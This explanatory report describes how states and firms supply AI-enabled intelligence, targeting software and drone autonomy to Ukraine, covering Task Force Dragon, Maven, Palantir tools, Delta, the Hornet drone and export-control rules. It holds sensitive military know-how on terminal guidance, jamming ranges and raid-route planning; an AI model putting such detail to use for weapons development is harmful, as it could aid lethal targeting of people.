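# Supplying AI-enabled military capabilities to partners at war

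## What suppliers transfer, and how software differs from a shipment of weapons

Supplying AI-enabled military capabilities to partners at war means giving or selling software, data and semi-autonomous machines to a country that is already fighting, to help it find and hit targets. The supplier may be a state or a private firm. Countries have armed each other in wartime for centuries, and most of the rules for doing so date from a time when they sent physical goods. Much of what suppliers now provide is a login, a stream of analysed satellite images, or a file that runs on a chip inside a drone. Russia's war against Ukraine is the best-documented case.

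"AI" here mostly means programs trained on many labelled images until they can pick out a truck or a gun in new footage, and other programs that sort the results. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that AI in Ukraine speeds up data processing, target identification and navigation while people keep the decision to kill. The study drew on open sources and on interviews with soldiers, developers and officials, some of whom have an interest in describing human control as intact. Still, its findings are consistent with an earlier report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That report, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, described most battlefield AI in about 2024 as experimental and supportive. The main change since then is in drones, where Kostiuk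 and colleagues date the serious arrival of machine learning to 2025.

### Three kinds of capability

Intelligence is information about the enemy and the analysis that makes it usable. Suppose a commercial satellite photographs a rail yard behind Russian lines on Monday and again on Thursday. Software compares the two images and marks a row of new fuel wagons, and an analyst checks the marks. The only thing the supplier then sends across the border is a message giving Ukrainian officers a location and a time. The US Army's Task Force Dragon, based in Germany, passed intelligence to Ukraine in roughly this way.

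The partner's own staff, by contrast, operate targeting and battle management software. AI-assisted targeting software finds, identifies or ranks possible targets in sensor data for a person to act on. A battle management system shows forces, sensors and targets on one shared map and assigns tasks. The standard Ukrainian example is Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 and handed to the defence ministry in 2023. According to CSIS, it combines reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, scouts and informants in occupied areas with data from allies. Ukrainians built Delta, so outside help often feeds a local system or runs alongside it, as the analytical tools of the US firm Palantir do.

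Drone autonomy is software that runs on the drone itself. The most common form is terminal guidance, which steers a drone through the last stretch to a chosen target without a radio link. Drones need it because of jamming, radio interference that breaks their link to the operator or to satellite navigation. For example, the pilot of a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself on its target, flies it to within sight of an armoured vehicle and marks the vehicle on a screen. The signal drops out close to the ground, but the onboard program keeps matching the marked shape in the camera image and corrects the course until impact. The German firm Helsing and the US firm Perennial Autonomy are among the outside suppliers of autonomy to Ukraine. Since 2024 the Ukrainian and Russian armies have also used a low-tech alternative, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio interference cannot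 affect.

A single strike can use all of these. Analysis of satellite images locates a depot, the depot appears on the shared map, an officer assigns it to a drone unit, and terminal guidance steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. An outside supplier may have provided the tools for one or several of these steps, and its share in the result varies accordingly.

### How a capability reaches the partner

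The most familiar channel is between governments. A state donates equipment, sells it, or shares information its agencies collect, usually under a standing agreement. Britain and Ukraine, for example, signed a 100 Year Partnership on 16 January 2025. Its pillars include "defence and security" and "science and technology", according to the UK government's *UK support to Ukraine* factsheet.

In a direct commercial sale, the firm contracts with the partner's ministry or armed forces. The firm's home government may still have to license the export, but that government does not own or deliver the goods. A third government may pay for them. Ukraine has made it easy for firms to sell to it. CSIS found that the Ukrainian government preferred adopting commercial AI to developing its own, simplified the rules for bringing new technology into the armed forces, and declined to regulate military AI.

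With a hosted service, the firm keeps the servers or satellites and gives the partner access. Ukraine, for example, moved critical government data to Microsoft's cloud. The most important hosted service at the front is Starlink, the satellite internet network of the US firm SpaceX, along with Starshield, SpaceX's service for government and military users. Starlink and Starshield are not AI systems, but drone video, shared maps and remote piloting all travel over such links. Kostiuk and colleagues judge that Ukrainian forces could not keep up their present tempo without commercial space services.

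Joint production gives part of the work to the partner's industry. A Ukrainian factory might build the airframe while a foreign firm supplies the guidance module, or a foreign plant might build a Ukrainian design. Once both sides have the drawings and the code, the supplier will find it much harder to withdraw the capability.

The last channel is closer to barter. The partner gives the firm access to its combat footage, and the firm provides technology in exchange or at a lower price. The footage is valuable because no test range can reproduce real vehicles under netting, in snow or smoke, filmed hurriedly through a failing video link. A firm that trains its models on this footage has a better product to sell to everyone else, so it has a reason to supply a country at war even at a loss.

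These channels mix in practice, and the company named on the contract may not have the final say. SpaceX runs Starshield, but the order to limit Ukraine's use of it in October 2026 came from inside the White House, according to two US officials and one Western official cited in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026).

### Why software behaves differently from a shell or a tank

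A supplier loses control of artillery shells once they cross the border, though it can refuse to send more. A tank leaves the partner somewhat more dependent on the supplier because it needs spare parts, ammunition and trained mechanics, but withholding these usually takes weeks or months to have an effect. Modern missiles also contain plenty of software, so the difference between supplying software and supplying weapons is one of degree, but it is large and has several causes.

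In the war in Ukraine, suppliers have to keep updating software after delivery. Executives of Ukrainian defence technology firms told CSIS that Russian forces once needed a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation, but now sometimes needed only two or three days. These executives have a reason to stress how quickly software becomes outdated, because they sell the next version. But their firms' behaviour is consistent with the claim. CSIS describes company engineers working near the front, in workshops and mobile repair vans, and refining their systems using feedback from the units that use them. A partner that receives a drone program without the engineers who maintain it will soon have an outdated program.

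A supplier can also restrict software from afar. It can close an account, let a licence key expire, slow a connection, or apply geofencing, which disables a service inside a boundary drawn on a map. Kostiuk and colleagues list geofencing and dependence on a single provider among the weaknesses that the war exposed in Ukraine's use of commercial space services. In October 2026 Ukraine complained that new limits on Starlink speeds and connections were hampering its defences, according to ABC News' *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support* (2026). How much power the supplier has depends on where the program runs. The supplier can stop a hosted service within minutes. Terminal guidance on a drone's own chip is designed to work without a connection, so unless the maker has built in an expiry date, it can only withhold updates, which makes the guidance less effective only as the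 enemy adapts.

Unlike a shell, which can be used only once, a model file can also be copied at almost no cost, and each copy works as well as the original. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper on the spread of military targeting technology, argues that an adversary can reproduce much of a model's behaviour without the file, by sending the model many queries and training a new one on the answers. This technique is known as model extraction. The paper is about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, which anyone can query over the internet. If a small vision model is sealed inside a drone, an adversary is more likely to obtain it by picking up a drone that failed to explode.

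Software can also send data from the partner back to the supplier. It can record what the camera filmed, what the program marked and whether the operator agreed, whereas a fired shell returns no data to its manufacturer. CSIS recommended that Washington build a structured system for collecting this data so that US companies could use results from Ukraine to improve their drones. Kostiuk and colleagues also treat such data as a strategic asset, and warn that NATO could lose a technological competition if China and Russia systematically collect battlefield data to train their own models. The partner can use its data as leverage in negotiations, but sharing it is also a security risk because the records show where its units were and how they fight.

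Finally, software can gain new functions without a new shipment. Delta started as a shared map without machine learning, and its developers added AI features later. Similarly, a government might approve a program for marking vehicles in reconnaissance video, and later updates might let it rank those vehicles by importance or send their positions to an attack drone. The hardware would look the same, so an official who wanted to know what the partner now had would need the right to see the release notes.

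### Licences, assurances and checks

Four terms from arms control law recur throughout the debate, and all of them took shape around physical goods.

An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or technical data abroad. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern weapons and other defence articles, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that both sets of rules already cover information and data. Sending a targeting model abroad over the internet can therefore require a licence, just as sending a missile does.

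An end-use assurance is the recipient's promise about who will use an item, where and for what purpose, and whether anyone else may receive it. Governments commonly ask for it in writing before they approve the export. For example, a recipient may promise not to fire a certain missile across a certain border.

End-use monitoring means the checks a supplier makes after delivery to see whether the recipient is keeping such promises. For missiles, an inspector can visit the depot and compare serial numbers with a list. Software gives the inspector less to count. The operator of a hosted service can still check its logs to see who used it and when, which is better than any depot visit. But a file copied onto a thousand drones may leave no trace that the supplier can reach.

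Retransfer means passing a supplied item or technology to a third party, and it usually needs the original supplier's consent. That requirement can extend to products that other countries build with supplied components. Khlaaf and colleagues note that a foreign-made item with 25 percent or more controlled US content may fall under the EAR when its maker exports it, so exporting a European drone with enough American parts could also require US permission. An accountant can calculate that percentage for a circuit board, but it is much less clear how anyone would calculate it for a model built by engineers in one country and improved with combat footage from another.

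### The war in Ukraine, 2022 to December 2026

Russia seized Ukrainian territory in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Its forces advanced quickly toward Kyiv before Ukrainian resistance pushed them back. According to DW's *Four years of war in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine then retook Kherson, Russia captured Bakhmut after a brutal siege, and a Ukrainian counteroffensive gained little.

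In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and Russian forces with North Korean help drove them out the following March. On 21 November 2024, days after Ukraine first fired American and British long-range missiles into Russia, Russia struck a Ukrainian military factory with the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile. Russia used the Oreshnik again on 8 January 2026, according to Justice Info's *Four years of war in Ukraine*. By then Donald Trump had returned to the White House and opened direct talks with Vladimir Putin, and in March 2025 the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week.

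By February 2026 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, and the war had become one of slow attrition. The ground war turned against Russia that autumn. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank that maps the front, judged on 1 November that Russian forces had lost the initiative across the theatre, and NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* added that they had lost more ground than they took for a second month. In November they gained less than 20 square kilometres, according to an AFP news agency figure cited in ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026). But ISW's analyst Bern (2026) reported in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* that Russia was intensifying its air campaign against Kyiv and other cities, with three consecutive daytime strikes.

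No ceasefire was holding in early December 2026. Trump had declared one by mid-October, but ABC News found both sides still shooting. Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough, and the next round had no date as of 4 December, Fenbert reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026). Two days after that report, France and the three Baltic states called on Russia to cease fire at once so that negotiations could begin. According to РБК's *Франция, Эстония, Латвия и Литва призвали Россию к немедленному прекращению огня* (2026), the Kremlin's position was that the aim should be peace and not a temporary truce.

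## How outside intelligence and targeting software reach Ukrainian forces

Most public knowledge of foreign help with Ukrainian targeting concerns a US Army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany. The New York Times exposed the secret cell there in March 2025, and the Deccan Herald ran the paper's own summary of the investigation as *Key takeaways from United States' secret military partnership with Ukraine*. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College monograph, adds useful detail on the rules for sharing, but cites the Times for nearly everything about the cell and so cannot confirm its account. *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, is a better check because she did hundreds of interviews of her own. Many of these reporters' sources took part in the work and have a reason to show that it mattered. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned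 to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, wonders whether she sometimes heard a curated version.

### Task Force Dragon

In February 2022 the Pentagon sent more than 300 people from the headquarters of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to Wiesbaden under Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue. Ukrainian generals met him there a month later. Over the following months the Americans and their partners set up a fusion centre, where officers from different agencies and countries combine the intelligence each has collected. The American, coalition and Ukrainian personnel who worked there were code-named Task Force Dragon. A Polish general served as Donahue's deputy and a British general ran the logistics hub, according to Evans in The Spectator, who draws on the Times. The key Ukrainian was General Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi.

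Each morning American and Ukrainian officers agreed on the day's priorities, such as a Russian unit, a type of equipment or a piece of infrastructure. Intelligence officers then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted messages for them, and the task force gave the Ukrainians the coordinates. Officials worried that the word "target" would sound provocative, so they called the locations "points of interest" and airborne threats "tracks of interest".

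Jones writes that Kyiv at first withheld its detailed plans from the Americans, fearing that sharing them would expose its weaknesses and discourage further support. That changed in the summer of 2022, when Ukraine wanted help planning its counteroffensive in the northeast. In October, a permanent body, the Security Assistance Group-Ukraine, replaced Task Force Dragon in Wiesbaden. It grew to 430 people and continued to share intelligence for the rest of Joe Biden's presidency.

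### One target, step by step

Suppose that in the summer of 2022 Russian trucks are unloading rockets at a railway siding 40 miles behind the front. The steps in this invented example follow the published accounts of how the cell and its software worked.

The first step is collecting intelligence. Government and commercial satellites photograph the area, while American and allied aircraft record radio and radar signals from over Poland and Romania. The Baltic states' intelligence services add their own intercepts, under an agreement with the Americans on which parts of Ukraine each would cover. Ukrainian drones film from closer in. People decide where to point the sensors, and they are looking for ammunition because it is on that morning's priority list. The sensors collect far more than anyone can examine. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the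 satellite firm Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

All this material then has to be combined on one map. At Wiesbaden the Americans did this with the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Before Maven, an analyst might have carried printouts between terminals with incompatible data formats. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In the example, the satellite picture, a burst of radio traffic and a drone clip appear at the same point on the map, but an officer still has to judge whether they belong to the same event.

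Next the image-recognition program, or classifier, draws a yellow box around each thing it recognises in the pictures and attaches a label, such as "truck". The program Maven used at the start of the invasion was poor at this, because it had been developed on other wars and had little training on snow or tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the Americans gathered more satellite images and pressed Microsoft, Amazon and other firms to retrain the algorithms overnight. Much of the training material came from images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv.

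An analyst then confirms or rejects the boxes. Outsiders can't easily tell how much thought goes into this. One American officer told Manson that he had agreed with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In another interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that the US military's decision cycle had people at six points, and that with Maven, computers were replacing them at three and leaving them a supervisory role at one. Her count comes from reporting in 2023 and 2024 and covers the American process in general, so it may not apply to Wiesbaden in 2022. In every version, a commander still made the final decision to strike.

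Once an analyst has confirmed the siding, the Americans send its location to Ukraine. Jones writes that from May 2022 the task force transmitted only the coordinates and a priority level over a secure system, not how it had found the place. The first trial involved a single stationary target. In March of that year, intelligence had typically reached Ukraine 30 minutes to an hour after American agencies received it. Manson says the time between an American find and Ukrainian action later fell to seconds in some cases. The volume also grew. According to Kraus, the XVIII Airborne Corps passed 70 points of interest on some days with Maven's help, and 267 on its busiest day.

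The Ukrainians decide what to do with the point. The clearest evidence that they had a real choice is the sinking of the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. American naval officers identified the ship to their Ukrainian counterparts during a routine call. Ukraine then hit it with missiles without warning the Americans, which angered and alarmed the officials involved. The Americans had more control over the use of HIMARS, the American launcher whose satellite-guided rockets reach about 50 miles. Task Force Dragon reviewed the Ukrainian target lists, advised where to put the launchers and suggested when to fire. According to the Times, it vetted and oversaw nearly every HIMARS strike in the first year. The siding is a HIMARS target, so an American would probably have looked at it again before a Ukrainian crew fired.

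Speed matters much more for mobile targets than for fixed ones, because a vehicle's coordinates go out of date as soon as it drives off. In 2022 Maven helped to find mostly depots, fuel stores and command posts. A year later, upgrades let the Ukrainians find mobile missile launchers and air defence radars, according to David's *Command & Deploy*, another review of Manson's book. *Accelerating the 'kill chain'* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces destroyed one Russian launcher 18 minutes after its discovery.

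*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir representatives told Rozouvan the company's platform can connect a sensor to a weapon so that a person only has to approve the target. They were speaking about trials and European militaries in general. The Wiesbaden arrangement required at least one more human decision because a message had to pass from one army to another.

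The last step is damage assessment. Maven users can watch the result of a strike through the same feeds used to find the target. New images of the siding appear on the map beside the old ones, and an analyst judges whether the rockets burned or the trucks had already left, in which case the search starts again.

### The rules on what the Americans could pass on

To avoid widening the war, American officials limited what they shared, then repeatedly loosened those limits. The table draws on Jones and the Times's summary.

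| When | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|
| First weeks of the invasion | General information about Russian forces in Donbas and Crimea, but no targeting data that would help Ukraine retake them |
| April 2022 | Intelligence for attacks on Russian forces in occupied Donbas and Crimea, but none for attacks on Russian territory |
| October 2022 | Points of interest for Russian ships just beyond Crimea's territorial waters, and CIA help with covert drone strikes on the port of Sevastopol |
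| Spring 2024 | Precise coordinates inside an "ops box", a zone of Russian territory along Ukraine's northern border |
| Later in 2024 | A larger box, after North Korean troops joined the fighting in Kursk, and then help with missile strikes on part of southern Russia |

A separate White House rule barred the Americans from giving the locations of senior Russian leaders, such as the chief of the armed forces, so Ukraine had to find them itself. The rule did not protect commanders in the field. The United States reportedly supplied the positions of mobile headquarters, and Ukrainian strikes on those headquarters killed generals.

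The CIA also had its own ban on helping to hit targets in Russia, but it could request a "variance", an exemption for a specific objective. American intelligence located a vast munitions depot at Toropets, 290 miles north of the Ukrainian border, and Ukrainian drones blew it up on 18 September 2024, leaving a crater as wide as a football field.

In 2022, people applied disclosure rules by reading each item before release, and critics in Washington complained that legal reviews slowed everything down. Palantir has since automated part of the work. According to CSIS, Maven now has a Machine-Assisted Disclosure feature, which tracks what the United States may show to which country and sends out cleared products automatically. A large language model helps staff search the policies. There is no report of the feature being used for Ukraine. If it becomes standard, the next partner at war could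 receive intelligence much faster, but a mistake in the policy library would also spread faster.

### Maven in Ukraine, and the dispute over precise data

*Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (2024), an extract from the book *New Cold Wars* published in the Australian Financial Review, describes a meeting on the Polish border early in the invasion. A senior American officer showed a Ukrainian general Maven on a tablet connected to Starlink. The general was sure his troops had retaken a city, but the information on the screen suggested otherwise. The officer proposed that he call a field commander, and the general learned from the call that they had not. According to the extract, Ukraine later received a version of the technology that did not depend on the most sensitive American intelligence or the most advanced American systems.

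The same extract is apparently the origin of the widely repeated claim that staff at "the pit", an intelligence centre at an unnamed American base in Europe, pointed the Ukrainians in the right direction but would "stop short of giving them precise targeting data". The New York Times published a report on the subject at almost the same time, and OECD's *US Military's Project Maven AI Causes Harm and Faces Limitations in Ukraine* (2024) lists that report under 23 April. The Kyiv Independent's summary of it contains the same quotation from Donahue as the extract and the same phrase about "21st-century data" in "19th-century trenches", so the book and the newspaper almost certainly carry the same reporting.

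Later retellings changed this account. The extract says that the software operated without the most sensitive inputs and, separately, that the Americans held back precise data. In 2026 Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, merged the two claims and wrote that the version of the software provided to Ukraine fell short of delivering precise targeting data, which the extract does not say.

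The Times's March 2025 investigation says nearly the opposite of its report from the year before. The investigation describes the partnership passing "precise targeting information" to Ukrainian soldiers, including coordinates to shoot at. The difference in dates does not explain the discrepancy, because the 2024 report is written in the present tense and, that same spring, the administration created the first "ops box", an area of Russian territory within which officers could give precise coordinates.

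Manson's reporting falls between the two accounts. According to Kraus, Manson's book says that a point of interest often included the elevation, a time stamp and a "slightly imprecise" location. Manson told Bateman that the Americans shared anything just short of the legal definition of a target. The accounts could be reconciled if an officer's rules reserve the word "target" for something his own side has decided to attack. He could then send an exact position and truthfully deny having sent a target.

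The imprecision could also have been an error in the coordinates. A satellite-guided rocket flies to the coordinate its crew enters. An error of 50 metres would hardly matter against a rail yard full of ammunition, but a single launcher would usually survive it. Ukrainian drones could have corrected the error, and the 2024 extract calls drone imagery a crucial source of precise targeting data.

It is well established that the Americans passed coordinates, since the Times in 2025 and Manson both report it from their own interviews. Nobody has yet shown how far off the "slightly imprecise" locations were, whether the Americans blurred them on purpose, or whether they kept doing so after 2022. It is also unclear whether Ukraine's reduced version of Maven displayed these points or they arrived only as separate messages.

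Ukrainian forces built what the extract calls a sort of shadow Project Maven without waiting for the answer to come from Wiesbaden. They used commercial satellite images, posts on Twitter and Telegram, and signals from Russian soldiers' mobile phones. The soldiers' own Instagram pictures revealed dug-in positions and camouflaged rocket launchers.

### Palantir's products in Ukrainian use

Palantir also deals with Ukraine directly. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022, and the company keeps a small team there to adapt its software to needs at the front. The Insider's *General AI*, a 2026 survey of AI in the Ukrainian military, describes several Palantir products, and the quality of the evidence varies by product.

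MetaConstellation is a tool for getting images from satellites run by different operators. Each satellite passes over a given spot only at certain times, so a commander who relies on a single operator may wait a long time for a picture. Using several operators shortens the wait for an image of a particular bridge or rail junction. The Insider states as fact that the Ukrainian military uses MetaConstellation for reconnaissance and targeting, but does not name an official who confirmed this.

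Gotham, Palantir's main platform for armies and intelligence agencies, looks for connections in data from satellites, radar, bank transactions and social media. It might, for example, link a movement of trucks to a seemingly unrelated intelligence report. It also lets a user direct sensors at a target and choose a weapon. The evidence that Ukraine uses Gotham is indirect. A demonstration video on Palantir's website briefly shows a battlefield in Ukraine, with icons that may represent units and a detected target, but this could be either a record of real use or a sales illustration. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister in the spring of 2026, said that Ukraine used Palantir systems to analyse and plan long-range strikes inside Russia, but he did not say which systems.

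According to The Insider, HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, uses a program called PRISMA to plan long-range drone raids. The program uses data from earlier missions, such as where the Russians shot drones down, which areas their radars covered and which routes previous waves took, to look for gaps in the air defences and propose new routes. PRISMA became public by accident in May 2026, when CNN broadcast a report on Ukraine's unmanned forces. Several shots showed maps labelled with the program's name, though nobody in the report mentioned it.

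In outline, such planning estimates a drone's chance of getting through by multiplying its chances on each leg of the flight. Three legs at 80 percent each give it about a 51 percent chance of arriving, while a detour of five legs at 90 percent gives it 59 percent, so the longer route is better if the fuel lasts. Those percentages are hard to estimate, but every raid provides new evidence, even when most of the drones are lost. The Insider writes that PRISMA can process thousands of routes at once, but gives no source for the figure. Since March 2026 Ukrainian forces have regularly reported hits 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front, though these do not show how much the software contributed.

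The claim that PRISMA is a layer on top of Palantir's Gotham comes from Arkhangel Spetsnaza, a pro-war Russian Telegram channel. It is consistent with what Fedorov said about Palantir and long-range strikes, and it may be right. But such a channel has an interest in presenting Ukrainian strikes as American ones, and Palantir has little commercial reason to correct the claim. No one with access has confirmed the link, so the only evidence is a name on a screen and a guess from a hostile source.

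### Delta

Ukraine's own battle management system, Delta, is easier to describe because its makers talk about it. It now has several modules. Delta Monitor is a shared map that shows both armies' positions in real time. Vezha collects drone video and analyses it with AI. Target Hub distributes targets among neighbouring units. Mission Control records which drone crews are flying, from where, along which routes and with what task. Delta also has a messenger, cloud storage and a marketplace where units spend electronic points on drones and other equipment.

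Ukraine can take a target through much the same steps as the siding went through without leaving Delta. Vezha finds a gun in drone footage, the gun appears on the Monitor map, Target Hub makes it available to the units within reach, and Mission Control shows which crew is free. Outside intelligence can enter this process at the map, as a mark alongside those from Ukrainian scouts and drones. Jones writes that by late 2022 Ukrainian commanders had enough intelligence capability of their own to act more independently of Wiesbaden.

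The US Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, said in May 2026 that the system joins every drone, sensor and strike platform into a single network. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called Ukraine's targeting system one of the most advanced in the world. Neither man is neutral, since Driscoll was pressing his own army to modernise and Palantir sells to Ukraine. The Insider reports that Ukrainians built most of the targeting system, with some help from Palantir.

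Field commanders said earlier, in *New Cold Wars*, that the picture of the battlefield had never reached soldiers' phones and tablets in the trenches as planners had hoped. But The Insider now describes troops following the front on those devices. Delta may have improved a good deal in two years, or the commanders and the ministry may be describing different parts of the front.

Delta's recordings are also used to train AI models. In August 2026 the defence ministry said that Ukrainian companies had gained access to Avengers Labs, a platform with about five million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Companies can train models there without seeing the sensitive data directly, and the ministry expects the resulting models to recognise targets and guide drones. Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine created with Palantir, works in a similar way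 but concentrates on aerial targets.

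## How outside firms supply autonomy for Ukrainian drones

Ukrainian firms made 96.2 percent of the aerial drones Ukraine's forces used in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Foreign suppliers matter more for the cameras, chips and software that let a drone do part of its job without a pilot. Some sell complete drones, and others sell modules that fit on other companies' drones. The paper's performance figures are estimates from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not test results.

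Manufacturers use "autonomous" for anything from a drone that holds its course to one that chooses what to attack. The functions below are ordered from least to most independent, so each leaves the operator less to decide than the one before.

### What the software does and what the operator decides

A drone can navigate by terrain images instead of satellite positioning. Before launch, technicians load satellite pictures and terrain data for the route. In flight, a camera films the ground, and the program finds the drone's position by matching the footage to the stored pictures. Between matches, it estimates the drone's movement from how features shift between frames, a technique called visual odometry. Small errors in that estimate add up, so the drone needs a fresh match from time to time. Flying higher also makes navigation harder because the camera picks up less usable detail on the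 ground. The US firm Skydio told CSIS that its drones could at first navigate this way only below 30 metres, and later managed 300.

Long-range drones have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, and their routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints. People still choose the target, the route and the timing. Operators of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, were also flying most of the final approach by hand at the time CSIS interviewed one of them.

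Target recognition runs a classifier like Maven's on the drone, where it also tracks moving objects. CSIS reports that its range grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. The operator sees labelled boxes and decides which, if any, to attack, but he has less to base that decision on if he cannot make out the object himself. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda quoted a user who was delighted that the AI could mark a target a kilometre away that he might not see. Even a correct label may not show whether a vehicle is a military target. One Ukrainian module, ZIR, recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but soldiers also travel in cars and minivans.

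Terminal guidance software takes over flying the drone from the operator in the final approach to a target. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), for which C.J. Chivers spent 18 months visiting workshops and front-line units, describes a test of a module made by the Ukrainian firm NORDA Dynamics. The pilot placed a square cursor over the image of a moving car, selected "pixel lock" and lifted his hands from the controller. The drone dived at the car, and he took back control just before impact. For half an hour, the driver could not evade the drone. The test was easy because it took place in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way and only one vehicle to follow.

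CSIS gives two reasons why handing control to the drone helps. Portable Russian jammers can break the link between pilot and drone within roughly 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, but a drone that locks on from farther out no longer needs the link. The video can also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. The operator still chooses the target and when to commit to the attack. He can call it off only while the link lasts, and he often hands over control because he expects to lose the link.

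In one kind of attack after the link is lost, the drone continues to a target that a person has already marked. A Ukrainian crew made such an attack near the village of Borysivka with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The crew agreed on a building and released the drone, which lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall.

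In the other form of autonomy, the drone finds a target by itself, and the operator makes all his decisions before launch, such as which area to search and which kinds of object to attack. Such a drone meets the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS found no such autonomy on the battlefield in its study, which covers events up to early 2025.

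### The Hornet

The Hornet is a fixed-wing one-way attack drone made by Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy. The company, then called Swift Beat, agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine with drones, but it does not publish even general specifications. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes the drone from media reports and Russian studies of wreckage, to avoid giving Russia new information. The drone has a wingspan of 2.2 metres, weighs about 15 kilograms at takeoff and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. Ukrainian units use it mainly against trucks and other vehicles on supply roads far behind the front.

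Published prices for the Hornet differ by a factor of two. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives $6,000, and Shumlianskyi cites an estimate of under €5,000 by Julian Röpke of the German newspaper Bild. The Insider gives $10,000 to $11,000. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* cites a range of $5,000 to $12,000 depending on configuration. Configuration may explain much of the disagreement, since some Hornets carry extras such as a Starlink terminal.

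In a typical attack, a catapult launches the drone, which follows a programmed route and navigates by images of the terrain if it loses the satellite signal. It then flies along a road, usually below 200 metres, while the recognition program compares the camera image with reference images of equipment. According to The Insider, the program can detect details such as a vehicle's size, the black number plates of the Russian military, track marks and painted V and Z signs. It ranks possible targets and shows them to the operator, who confirms one.

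The Hornet's cameras allow it to lock on at an average distance of 300 to 500 metres, just outside the jamming radius that CSIS describes. At the speeds Shumlianskyi gives, from 100 kilometres an hour in level flight to 200 in a dive, the drone covers that distance in about 5 to 18 seconds. An operator who notices a mistake after lock-on therefore has little time to correct it, even if the link holds. Shumlianskyi also mentions reports that the automatic dive sometimes failed because the system did not allow for small obstacles or could not manoeuvre sharply enough.

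It is less clear what the Hornet does if the link fails before the operator confirms a target. The Insider writes that the drone then selects a target and attacks it on its own, but gives no source. Shumlianskyi says only that the operator decides which of the detected targets to engage. The Insider's passage on lock-on distances matches his almost word for word, so the two are probably not independent sources on the drone's technical details.

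Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, has described the Hornet drone's software in two ways. In a July report for the Russian state broadcaster, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026), he said that the Americans left the choice of target entirely to program code, so the drone might hit a bus full of children. By October, in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he was calling the drone's "smart AI" a myth and saying that it used preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. The statements could both be true, because a simple preset rule can also select a target. But the first helped portray the weapon as indiscriminate, and the second helped make it look unimpressive.

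Kuzyakin probably does not know either. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian forces captured and took apart the hardware without obtaining the software that makes it work. An engineer can learn from wreckage which cameras and radios a drone carried, but not what its code would have done after losing its radio link. A drone that already recognises and ranks vehicles could readily select a target without a link, so The Insider may be right, but its claim rests on a single unsourced report.

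### Merops, Auterion and Helsing

Perennial Autonomy also makes Merops, an interceptor drone for use against the Shahed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. It combines a fast airframe with software that detects a target in the air, tracks it and steers towards it. Recognising a target is easier in the air than on a road, because the background is mostly sky and there are few civilian objects to confuse with a Shahed. At least some of Ukraine's interceptor systems still involve a human operator. РБК described them in August 2026 as helping the operator lock on to a target and hold it.

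The Insider calls Merops effective and reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Shaheds rose from 83 to 91 percent in six months. That rate covers all of Ukraine's air defences, including guns, missiles and other interceptors, so it does not measure Merops's own contribution.

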